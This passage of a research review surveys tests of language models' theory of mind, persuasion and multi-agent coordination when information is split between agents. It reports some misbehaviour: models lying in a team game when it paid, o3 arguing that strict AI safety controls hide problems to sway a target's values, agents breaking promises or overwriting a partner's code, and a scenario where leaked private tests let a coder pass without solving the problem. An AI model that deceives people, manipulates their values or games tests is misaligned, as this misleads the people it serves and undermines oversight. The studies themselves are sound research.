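A model guessing at random would pick the right continuation a quarter of the time, so something about the wrong options evidently attracted the models that scored below that. GPT-4o wrote those options to resemble the right one, and the other models may have been drawn to their content or their style, a risk that Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. When the researchers replaced these options with continuations from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored above 90% on two of the three kinds of dialogue. They conclude that this easier version lets models match topics instead of reasoning about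 minds.

Yadav and colleagues also gave Gemini's written reasoning to a weaker model, Mistral 24B, whose score rose from 5.9% to 60.0%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7.0%. The researchers infer that Gemini has a transferable method. But the reasoning still contained the steps where Gemini ruled out options, and GPT-5 was usually wrong, so Mistral may just have taken the answer that each model's reasoning pointed to.

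The forecasting task is also unlike anything a chatbot does, since a participant in a conversation can always see what the other person just said. Models did steadily better as the researchers restored more of the dialogue. DialToM therefore gives good evidence that most of these models make poor use of a description of someone's mental state without the dialogue, but weaker evidence about how they would do in an actual conversation.

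### Acting on what others know

In the tests so far, the model answers questions about other people. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, instead had models try to create beliefs in others. For example, a model might have to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms so that Olivia believes an object is in the wrong room. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more across settings than theirs. For false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it only answered questions about the same situation. GPT-5 showed no clear difference. Some stronger models therefore seem to use information about others' beliefs as well as they can state it, at least when they see everything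 that happens and control everyone's movements.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) places the model inside the scene, on a team of two playing against two opponents. They are in a room where people put objects into containers and move them around. At the end, one player has to name what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before this, the model can ask someone, tell someone or pass. Asking or telling loses the team half a point. The model should therefore tell a teammate who has missed a change, pass if the teammate already knows, and avoid helping an opponent.

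Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, with and without letting them write out their reasoning before acting. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The most recent models matched people at judging what other players knew, but still did no better than chance at recognising what they themselves did not know. In one scenario, the model puts a stapler in a bag and leaves while its teammate and an opponent are still in the room. The description contains only what the model saw, so the stapler is the last object it mentions. To realise that the bag may now hold something else, the model has to notice that it could not see what happened after it left.

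One of Ackerman's control experiments largely answers the objection that the scoring justifies not asking. A player who asks ends up with half a point at most, so asking is the better choice only if the object has more likely than not been moved, and nothing in the scenario establishes that. In the control, Ackerman replaced the choice of action with simple questions about who knew what, with no points at stake. Six models correctly answered 99.7% of the questions about a teammate's false belief and 95.0% of those about whether the teammate knew, but only 61.5% of those about their own knowledge.

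In another control, the prompt replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and believed. Scores for recognising one's own ignorance rose from 53.2% to 91.9%, and scores for telling a teammate's true belief from a false one rose from 64.3% to 97.4%. The models thus understood the rules and could act on the players' knowledge and beliefs when the prompt stated them explicitly.

Written reasoning had much the same effect, presumably because the model spells things out for itself. It made the best models nearly perfect on every task. Without reasoning, models tended to tell the answering player what was in the container, even if that player was an opponent. Reasoning made them better at withholding this information. They also sometimes lied when lying helped them, although the latest versions lied less than earlier ones.

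The human comparison used ten people whom Ackerman recruited through online groups about AI alignment, so it shows little more than that people can do the tasks. The failure on self-knowledge still matters a good deal for conversation, because people usually ask a question only after noticing that they don't know something.

### Persuading someone whose values are hidden

Finding out what another person knows takes several steps, and a model can fail even if it asks. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a persuasion game to study this. A persuader has to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. There are nine facts, one for each proposal's effect on each of three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. The target initially prefers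 C, but switches to A if it learns two particular facts. If it learns all nine, it prefers B.

The persuader sees what the target knows and values in the revealed condition, and has to ask or infer it in the hidden condition. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything and changed its choice only in response to relevant facts. People played the target in the other two experiments, using values the researchers assigned them in the second and their own values in the third. The model was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing A.

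| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person, assigned values | hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person, assigned values | revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person, own values | hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person, own values | revealed | 94% | 54% |

A persuader who states facts at random does very badly against the program. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two spoil the result and the other five change nothing. The chance of success after *n* random draws, with repeats allowed, is

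P(*n*) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the probability that draws from the remaining seven include both useful ones. Their product peaks at 7.5% for six draws. In the hidden condition, o3 stated an average of 5.3 facts per game and succeeded 6% of the time, about as often as random choice would. It also asked 4.7 questions per game, but either the questions were poor or it made little use of the answers. People asked 6.1 questions and stated only 2.5 facts.

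Seeing the target's values helped o3 a great deal but didn't help people. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 was good at calculating which facts would change the target's mind but bad at drawing out the information it needed, while people had more trouble with the calculation. They add that o3's failure could also be due to weak planning or memory, or to the program's unhelpful manner, which is unlike most human conversation.

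With human targets in the hidden condition, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although neither difference was statistically significant. In the second experiment, o3 succeeded in about half of these games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues found that the program, given the same facts, would have chosen A in only 2% of the hidden games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

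The human targets were easier to persuade than the program. They often volunteered what they wanted to know. When two proposals looked equally good to them, they could choose the one the persuader favored, whereas the program always stuck with its earlier choice. Some may also have responded to rhetoric. In one conversation, o3 seems to argue that strict safety controls often hide problems, which is an attempt to change what the target values. None of this requires an accurate picture of the target, so successful persuasion is poor evidence that the persuader has one. This is also true of the human persuaders, who asked far fewer questions when their targets were people too.

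These comparisons are fairly small. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 182 of 413 games because the target's first choice didn't match the assigned values, and the 94% in the third experiment comes from 18 games. Models have also improved a lot since o3.

### Beliefs inside the network

Researchers can also look for beliefs in the numbers a network computes while it reads. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to extract one piece of information from these numbers. In a 2024 study summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Their probes could recover what the main character believed separately from what the all-knowing reader knew, which suggests that even these models did not simply merge the character's view with their own.

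A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but not that the model uses it to answer. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) went beyond probing with causal experiments. They tested whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. To do this, they used a method from neuroscience for locating the parts of a network that serve a particular function. They found "suggestive evidence" of shared mechanisms, as one would expect if models reuse representations of mental states across tasks.

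These representations may not be specifically about minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) attributes the models' success to general mechanisms for detecting divergence. Psychologists have long had a similar worry about people, and compare false beliefs with outdated photographs. A photograph of a toy in a drawer becomes wrong when someone moves the toy, much as Jill's belief does, but nobody needs a theory of mind to understand the photograph. A mechanism that detects when a record no longer matches the world could solve both problems. It is less clear how it would help with a buyer's secret limit or a client's distrust, where there may be no outdated record to detect.

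Evidence from models' internals also doesn't explain why they can state what someone believes but fail to use it. The models Ackerman tested could answer questions about a teammate's false belief almost perfectly, yet they often chose the wrong action. He suggests that they track beliefs in a form they can't use for further reasoning until they write the beliefs down.

### How well people do

People also overestimate what others know. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber (1989) called this the curse of knowledge. In their study, better-informed people could not fully ignore what they knew when predicting the judgments of less-informed people. Nicholas Epley and colleagues (2004) described perspective-taking as anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from their own view and correct it for the differences they notice, usually by too little. GPT-4o's judgment about Mary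 and her moldy chips looks like an extreme case of the same error.

People also make mistakes on these tests. Graduate students failed one FANToM scenario in eight, and human persuaders failed against the program in about seven games out of ten. Untrained online workers correctly answered 24% to 32% of DialToM's questions about a speaker's state of mind, hardly better than guessing, which DialToM attributes partly to inattention. A model can therefore outscore the people in a study without being especially good at reasoning about other minds.

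Whether a model should share these human errors depends on its purpose. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), the editors of the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, argue that human biases can be useful in social life because they save effort and foster trust, but doubt that AI should aim to copy human social intelligence. A model that simulates a seller should be wrong about what buyers know roughly as often as real sellers are. An assistant explaining a diagnosis should avoid this mistake, because it would leave out something the patient needs to hear.

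## Can models coordinate when each holds part of the information?

Most of the tests described so far ask a model about people whose situation it can read in full. To test models as participants, researchers usually have them work together and compare them with one model that has all the information. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) writes the comparison as a formula:

tax = max(*v*₁, *v*₂) − *v*₁₂

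Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two models' average scores when each works alone with all the information, and *v*₁₂ is their score as a pair when each sees only part of it. An ideal solo player could never do worse than the pair, because it could work out what the pair would have done and do the same. Real models fall short of this ideal, so the tax can be negative, as it was in a few of the study's comparisons.

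A pair of models may do worse because they misjudge what information each partner has and needs. They may also judge this correctly but plan badly, talk too much, stop too soon or ignore each other's messages. Training would have to correct different things in these two cases, so it matters which experiments can distinguish them.

### Five games with a fixed number of tokens

In *MT-PINGEVAL*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had pairs of models play five cooperative games. In chess, each player sees one position from the same match, and together they work out which came first. In COVR, each player sees one of two pictures, and together they answer a question about both, such as whether there is a bowl on a bedroom table and a paper towel on a cafeteria table. In MD3 and tangram, a "describer" sees one picture and a "guesser" tries to find it among six photographs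 (MD3) or four geometric shapes (tangram), or says that none matches. The name-game is a version of the mutual-friend game, with 9, 16 or 25 people on each list and five details about each person. The researchers chose boards, pictures and tables because a player can't easily copy them into a short message.

Games last 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns, and each player may use 128 tokens in total regardless of the game's length. In a two-turn game, one player sends up to 128 tokens and the other answers. In a 16-turn game, each player has eight turns of 16 tokens.

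A competent pair should never do worse with more turns. Suppose Alice can describe a photograph in 128 tokens well enough for Bob to find it. In the 16-turn game, she can send the same description in eight pieces, with Bob saying "go on" until the last piece and then answering. They would do as well as before, and Bob could also ask questions between pieces. If two of his photographs show a bird with a yellow head, he can ask which way the bird is facing.

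How much interruption helps depends on the game. Eisenstein and colleagues call a game "level-*k* interactive" if the players can reach a given score in *k* turns of limited length. If Bob only has to name the animal in Alice's picture, one message from her is enough. If he has to judge whether his picture contains more beads than hers, he can ask how many she sees and she can answer, which takes two messages. The level also depends on how well the players encode information and draw inferences, so nobody can calculate it in advance. A flat score might therefore mean that the game offers little to gain from conversation, but that can't explain a falling score.

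The scores mostly stayed flat or fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking (private reasoning that does not count towards the limit) scored 61.5% on COVR with two turns and 58.8% with 16. With 1,000 dialogues per setting, a fall of that size could be due to chance, but the expected rise did not appear. Without thinking, the same model improved from 53.2% to 59.3%, so conversation may partly substitute for private reasoning. The Gemini models also improved somewhat at chess without thinking.

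In the two picture-matching games, every model did worse when allowed more turns, mainly because the players stopped early. On MD3, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average. By then the describer had typically spoken only once or twice, using at most 32 of its 128 tokens. The researchers had told the guesser in the prompt that asking was better than guessing wrongly, and had already adjusted the prompt to discourage early answers.

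Only the name game showed a large improvement, and most of that was luck. Models tended to name one person per turn and hope for a match. If both players name people from their own lists at random and keep the last turn for the answer, one of them will mention the shared person about 98% of the time in a 16-turn game with nine people on each list, compared with 31% in a four-turn game. With 25 people on each list, the figures are 51% and 12%. Scores therefore rise with the number of turns even if neither player uses what the other says. Eisenstein and colleagues ran a simple program that guesses this way, and in 16-turn games it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking. They add that people also find it hard to think of a good strategy for this game.

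Newer Gemini models showed similar trends. In another test of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the researchers fixed the number of tokens per turn, so players could say more in total in longer games. The model improved at chess but made no consistent gains in COVR or the two picture-matching games.

### Why the extra turns didn't help

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether models agree too readily with their partners, and found that this did little damage. When Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking proposed an answer without committing to it in eight-turn chess games, and its partner accepted, the answer was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 91.4% for all its games. The models did show some empty politeness, as when one player, Bob, apologised for placing his black bishop on G4 and then placed it there again.

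Wordiness doesn't explain the results either. The models' messages contained a higher proportion of new, meaningful words than comparable human speech, and this proportion didn't predict success. The content of the messages seems to have mattered more. A good way to compare two chess positions is to count the pieces, since the number can only fall during a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this, but the other models tended to list the positions of apparently random pieces. Their approach looks like poor planning, because a player can see that the piece count is useful without knowing anything about the partner. It is harder to tell why the guesser stopped early. It may not have inferred that the describer could add something useful, or it may have inferred this and answered anyway.

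In an earlier study of a similar picture-matching task, people found the right picture 86% to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models. They also had 12 wrong pictures to rule out, although they always knew that one picture matched. They took about 5.5 short turns and 60 words per picture. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that people communicate more efficiently, but this is less certain than the difference in accuracy, because 60 words is nearly 80 tokens and most models used fewer than 50 tokens per player. People were also speaking aloud under time pressure, with no limit on words.

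### Choosing the same word without talking

The word-matching game of Rocca and colleagues involves no conversation, so neither wordiness nor stopping early can cause a failure. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", and the best choice depends on what each player knows.

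| Condition | What the tailor knows | What the surgeon knows | Expected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual knowledge | The partner is a surgeon | The partner is a tailor | stitches |
| One-sided knowledge | The partner is a surgeon | The partner's job is unknown, but the partner knows the surgeon's | scalpel |
| No knowledge | Nothing about the partner | Nothing about the partner | bicycle |

When both players know both professions, "stitches" is the natural choice because it relates to both tailoring and surgery. In the one-sided condition, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor should realise this and choose "scalpel", and the surgeon should expect that choice. When neither knows the other's profession, each should ignore words that come to mind because of their own job, which leaves "bicycle". The prompts also state what each player knows about the other's knowledge.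 If both players always choose the word for their own profession, they fail in all three conditions.

Rocca and colleagues ran ten scenarios with three versions of the prompt, which made 1,260 games for 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others did so in only about 20% to 30% of the one-sided games. That is still better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word one time in 16. With no knowledge, nearly all models failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. With that prompt, most succeeded in 10% to 30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it.

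The expected answer is least convincing in the no-knowledge condition. "Stitches" also stands out because it is the only word that goes with two of the others, and a tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the partner works in medicine. But this ambiguity doesn't excuse most of the failures, in which at least one player chose the word for its own profession.

Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the errors in the models' written reasoning. In the one-sided condition, models most often misstated or ignored what the other player knew. One model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew its profession, which contradicted the prompt. In the no-knowledge condition, models most often assumed that a word obvious to them was obvious to everyone. In many other failures, the model correctly described what both players knew but still chose the wrong word. The game therefore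 gives good evidence that models misjudge what their partner knows, and also that they fail to act on correct judgments. The researchers have not yet measured how well Gemini's classifications agree with people's, and Gemini also classified errors in its own reasoning.

The comparison is mainly between one leading model and 13 smaller ones, and none of the open models has more than 31 billion parameters. Two of the ten scenarios, involving a tailor and a surgeon, are worded almost identically. There is no human baseline.

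The game may also be easier for a model paired with a copy of itself, because it will usually be right to assume that its partner reasons the same way. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six teams of three different models in a game world. All six scored lower on coordination than the average their members achieved in teams of identical models, although most scored higher on ordinary tasks.

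### Groups that need to pool their facts

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) borrows a design that psychologists have used since the 1980s to study committees. All members of a group share some facts that favor the wrong choice, and each member also has private facts that point to the right one. They aren't told that their information differs. The resulting test, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks for groups of three or four.

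In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know the basic facts about the three options. West City lies across a bridge and has well-stocked hotels, East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and North Hill has only a school without much privacy. A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, but not the driveway. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. Each private fact means little without its counterpart, so an agent may easily not realize that its own is worth mentioning.

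Groups whose agents each held some of the facts got 30.1% right on average across 15 models, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 67.1%, 31 points below its score with full information. The most recent models in the study were from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, which other models have since overtaken.

People find this hard too. On three of the tasks, they chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% afterwards, and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. Discussion therefore closed a little over half the gap between having some of the facts and having all of them. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion and scored 73.3% with all the facts, so discussion closed less than a third of its gap.

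In another experiment, Li and colleagues made every agent state all its information in its first message, then let the discussion continue as usual. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could evidently combine the facts once someone had mentioned them, which suggests that the failure lay in sharing them. However, the starting scores are strangely low, since Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55.0% over all 65 tasks. The true improvement is probably smaller, but it would still be large.

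The agents do poorly only partly because they don't know that their information differs. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues used for most of their experiments, GPT-4.1 usually scored 20% to 23%. Telling the agents that they had different information raised this to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Longer discussions didn't reliably help. The score rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20, perhaps because the agents reinforced a wrong consensus.

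Some models scored poorly partly because their agents agreed too soon. When one of four GPT-4.1 agents was told to argue against the others, the group's score rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 88.9% to 30.6%, so adding a dissenter does not help every model. A short procedure helped all three models tested with it. For two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 72.7%, also a clear improvement on its 55.0% average for the whole test.

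Larger groups did worse. Discussion improved the scores of three-agent groups by 35 points and those of seven-agent groups by less than one, although the larger groups were given different tasks, with only five tasks for each group size. Recent models may cope better with larger groups. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams of two to four agents on physical tasks, the performance of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable as teams grew, while that of weaker open models declined more sharply.

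### Programmers who share a codebase

Software gives a more practical test, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same code. Each agent saw only its own assignment, but they could message each other at any time. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent adding both features. Messaging made the agents' edits less likely to conflict but didn't raise the success rate. Some messages were vague or late, and some questions went unanswered. Some agents also broke explicit promises or had wrong expectations about what their partner was doing.

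Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, varied what the agents knew about each other. Their agents work for different people, who may not know of one another. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code have to fit together. For example, one agent's function returns a list while the other's code expects a dictionary. In "contradictory" tasks, both agents need to change the same lines in ways that clash, although there is a solution that satisfies both people. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

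| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents, aware of each other but unable to talk | 26 | 60 |
| Two agents that can send messages | 20 | 63 |
| Two agents told to announce and reconcile changes | 22 | 71 |
| Two agents that can send messages and see each other's request | 56 | 83 |
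| One agent works after the other has finished | 54 | 77 |

Knowing about the partner didn't help significantly, and neither did most ways of exchanging messages. The best messaging method, which used a faster system, reached 32% and 77%. Showing each agent the other's request brought the pair's results close to the single agent's. The request is a short text that either agent could have sent or asked for, so much of the gap seems to come from information that the agents failed to exchange. Another possible explanation is that an agent that sees both requests can write the whole solution by itself, which removes much of the need to coordinate.

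The agents could mostly do the individual work. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two passed the joint tests. Sometimes the agents exchanged the right information and agreed on a correct design, but still failed because they changed variable names or quotation marks in ways that caused conflicts, each left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code.

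One result does suggest that agents model their partners poorly. Mediratta and colleagues had agents work one after the other and let some of them see the history of earlier edits. The later agent overwrote its predecessor's work in 30% of hand-offs with the history, compared with 15% without it. The transcripts suggest that agents with the history compared the earlier edits with their own request and took them for failed attempts at it. Without the history, some agents treated the same code as an existing part of the program and built on it. The agents that mistook the edits for failed attempts seem to assume that their partner had the same goal, much as the players in the word game assume that their partner has the same associations.

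### When the facts arrive but nobody acts on them

Delegation to separate agents also causes trouble outside programming. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each agent serves one person. One of its four settings is a fully booked clinic, where agents must find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine patients. In half of the scenarios, one call contains all the facts that make a case urgent. In the other half, those facts are spread over two to five calls, and in a team each caller has a separate agent. The agents can message each other and read shared patient notes. The table gives the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient they had moved.

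| Model | Facts in one call: team | Facts in one call: coordinator | Scattered facts: team | Scattered facts: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |

GPT-5.6-sol's teams handled urgent patients well until they had to pool information. Scattering the facts widened the gap between team and coordinator from 4 points to 36. Claude Opus 5's teams trailed the coordinator by 12 to 14 points whether or not the facts were scattered, so their difficulty with teamwork had a different cause.

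The records of missed patients support this. In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 missed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted. That agent often booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents lacked information more often, and at least one agent had all the facts in only 47% of its missed cases. Paliskara and colleagues then told the teams not to put urgent patients off, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate across all scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. That is above its coordinator's 84.3%, but the researchers tested these instructions only on teams.

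More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5's teams did better when the agents couldn't message each other (81.0% against 69.5%), probably because they could already pass on facts through the shared notes. In a setting without such notes, where agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a limited computing budget, silent teams of Opus 5 achieved 7% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams that could talk and 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams also contained more idle agents. The share of Sonnet 5's agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

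In the personal-assistant setting, where agents place a group food order or book a trip, the main problem was timing. One user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was sent this request in 94% to 99% of cases, but the message reached its context before it acted in only 47% to 67%. The agent honored the request much more often when it had the message. The software partly caused the timing problem, because the way it delivered messages let an agent check out before seeing them.

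Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% when they reran the orders without the rule. The rule makes the agent read what other people have already said but doesn't otherwise help it work out what they want, so stopping too soon must have caused many of these failures.

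### Telling each helper what it needs

A model that manages other agents, by contrast, can see everything and has to decide who should know what. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision before any conversation starts, whereas SOTOPIA-TOM scores how models share and withhold information while they talk. The model receives a list of roles and a shuffled set of instructions and background facts, and has to give each role exactly the pieces it needs. In one version it lists the pieces for each role, and in the other it writes the prompts.

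In one of the 110 scenarios, a dispatcher manages a theorist, a coder and two reviewers, one for the theorist and one for the coder. The coder needs the rules for writing the solution, and the reviewers need the rules for scoring it. All four agents need the instruction to report difficulties at the end of a turn, but the dispatcher doesn't, because it only receives the reports. Every scenario also contains a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which helps the model that writes the prompts but none of the agents that read them. Some mistakes could do harm, for example if the dispatcher gives a reviewer's private tests to the coder, who can then write code that passes them without solving the problem.

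GPT-5.5 did best of 33 models, with 62.0% of its answers entirely right. The average was 17.2%, and two later models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5, scored 35.7% and 31.4%. When listing the pieces for each role, GPT-5.5 included about 0.5 unneeded pieces per answer, compared with about 2 for the average model.

The pass rates understate the models' ability, because one misplaced piece fails the whole answer. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.7% of the listing tasks, but it assigned 95.3% of the pieces that the roles needed, and 94.3% of what it assigned was correct. The answer key also reflects the judgment of the five researchers, who checked it among themselves but not with outsiders.

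Comparing the two versions could in principle show whether models know what each role needs but fail to act on it. But GPT-5.5 did better at writing the prompts (68.6%) than at listing the pieces (55.5%), while Claude Fable 5 did worse at writing them (24.1% against 38.6%). The scoring also differs, because a program checks the written prompts for distinctive phrases and can miss a good paraphrase. Sun and colleagues also asked three small models to note which pieces each role needed, and why, before writing the prompts. None of them passed more often, so these models' difficulty probably isn't just a failure to apply what they already know.

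Managers in Sun and colleagues' study typically erred by sharing too much with their helpers, whereas the agents in HiddenBench shared too little. Both errors can come from not considering what the recipient needs. But giving every helper some extra background is a reasonable precaution when a manager isn't sure what they need, and Sun and colleagues did not run the helpers to see whether the extra text made their work worse.

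## Does learning from text written with an all-knowing view cause the weakness?

Models learn most of what they know about people from text, and a text's writer often knows more than anyone in it. This could make models bad at handling information asymmetry in two ways. First, a model that mostly reads text by all-knowing narrators during pretraining may get little practice at seeing a situation from one person's point of view. Second, a model trained to imitate a speaker who had extra information will copy the speaker's choices without the information behind them. The evidence about pretraining is indirect. The problem with imitation follows from probability theory, and researchers have demonstrated it in simple games and simulated robots, but hardly at all in conversation.

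### What stories leave out

In *Social World Models*, Zhou and colleagues argue that text is a poor record of social life. Writers mainly report events that stand out and rarely state what people believe or how a scene looks to each person. They also often take an all-knowing viewpoint that nobody has in real life.

For example, a narrator might write that Anna sold the car on Monday and that Tom went out to the garage with his keys on Tuesday. The narrator doesn't mention that Tom hasn't heard about the sale. Human readers infer this from experience, but a model has to learn to do so from many passages that also leave such facts out.

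Zhou and colleagues base this claim on earlier narrative research and don't test it. Their experiments test a remedy, a written record of what each character sees and thinks. Such a record could help regardless of what causes the weakness, so its success wouldn't show that all-knowing text is the cause.

### What a writer's words give away

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a reason to expect that learning from text would instead help models track what different people believe. People write with particular beliefs and goals, so a model can predict their next words better if it works out what those are. In one example, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected both to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that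 Pat predicted the ball would land first, and added that this was wrong.

Andreas also built a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed one set of facts, another believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 short articles without telling it who wrote which. Halfway through an article, a simple probe of the network's internal state could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, 89% of the network's output matched that type.

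Predicting text can therefore teach a model to infer an author's beliefs, at least when each document has one author whose beliefs don't change. But the toy authors only list facts. They have no reader, so they never need to consider what someone else doesn't know. Andreas describes the evidence from real models as covering "narrow slices" of belief and intention. He also points out that learning a hidden variable from text alone often goes wrong, and suggests adding some documents, even just a few, with notes on what their authors believed and wanted.

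The two arguments are compatible because they apply to different kinds of text. A novelist knows what every character knows, so inferring the novelist's beliefs doesn't require separating one character's knowledge from another's. But the writer of an email or a forum question doesn't know what the reply will be. To predict the transcript of a real conversation, a model has to infer two people's private information from their words. So how well pretraining prepares a model should depend on the mix of these texts, which neither Andreas nor Zhou and colleagues measured.

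### False beliefs in 41 open models

If learning from text written with an all-knowing view prevented models from learning about ignorance, their predictions shouldn't depend on what a character has seen. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested this on 41 open-weight models from five families, using 192 short passages based on 12 stories. In one story, David leaves some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while David is there or while he is out buying snacks. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence about where David thinks the wine is, or where he goes to look for it. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge". They also varied the order in which the passages mentioned the two places, so a model couldn't do well just by repeating the first or the latest one.

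In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities reliably shifted in the right direction depending on whether the character saw the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and the best models reached 74.5%. Of the 613 people who each read one passage, 82.7% answered correctly. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions had a significant effect. The researchers tested seven more models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven showed the same reliable shift, but the best scored 73.4%, so greater size didn't bring them up to the human level.

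Predicting text therefore teaches some models to take into account what a character has seen, which rules out the strongest version of the claim about pretraining. The models still do worse than people, although they were trained on far more text than any person has read. Trott and colleagues don't know why, and mention experience of the physical world, social interaction and innate biology as possible explanations.

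The study can't show whether all-knowing narration contributes to the gap, because the researchers tested finished models and did not vary the viewpoint of the training text. The correlation with size may arise because larger models are better at inferring beliefs, or because they have absorbed more stories of this kind. A direct test would be to train two identical models on text about the same events, one on all-knowing narration and the other on letters, transcripts and first-person accounts.

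### What models learn from the word "thinks"

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models from six families on the same 192 passages. Larger models did better on passages in which the character missed the move but worse on those in which the character saw it.

The clearest results come from OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of pretraining, before any training as an assistant. Each figure is based on 48 passages.

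| Parameters | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| 7 billion | 4.2 | 56.2 | 100.0 | 68.8 |
| 13 billion | 54.2 | 93.8 | 89.6 | 18.8 |
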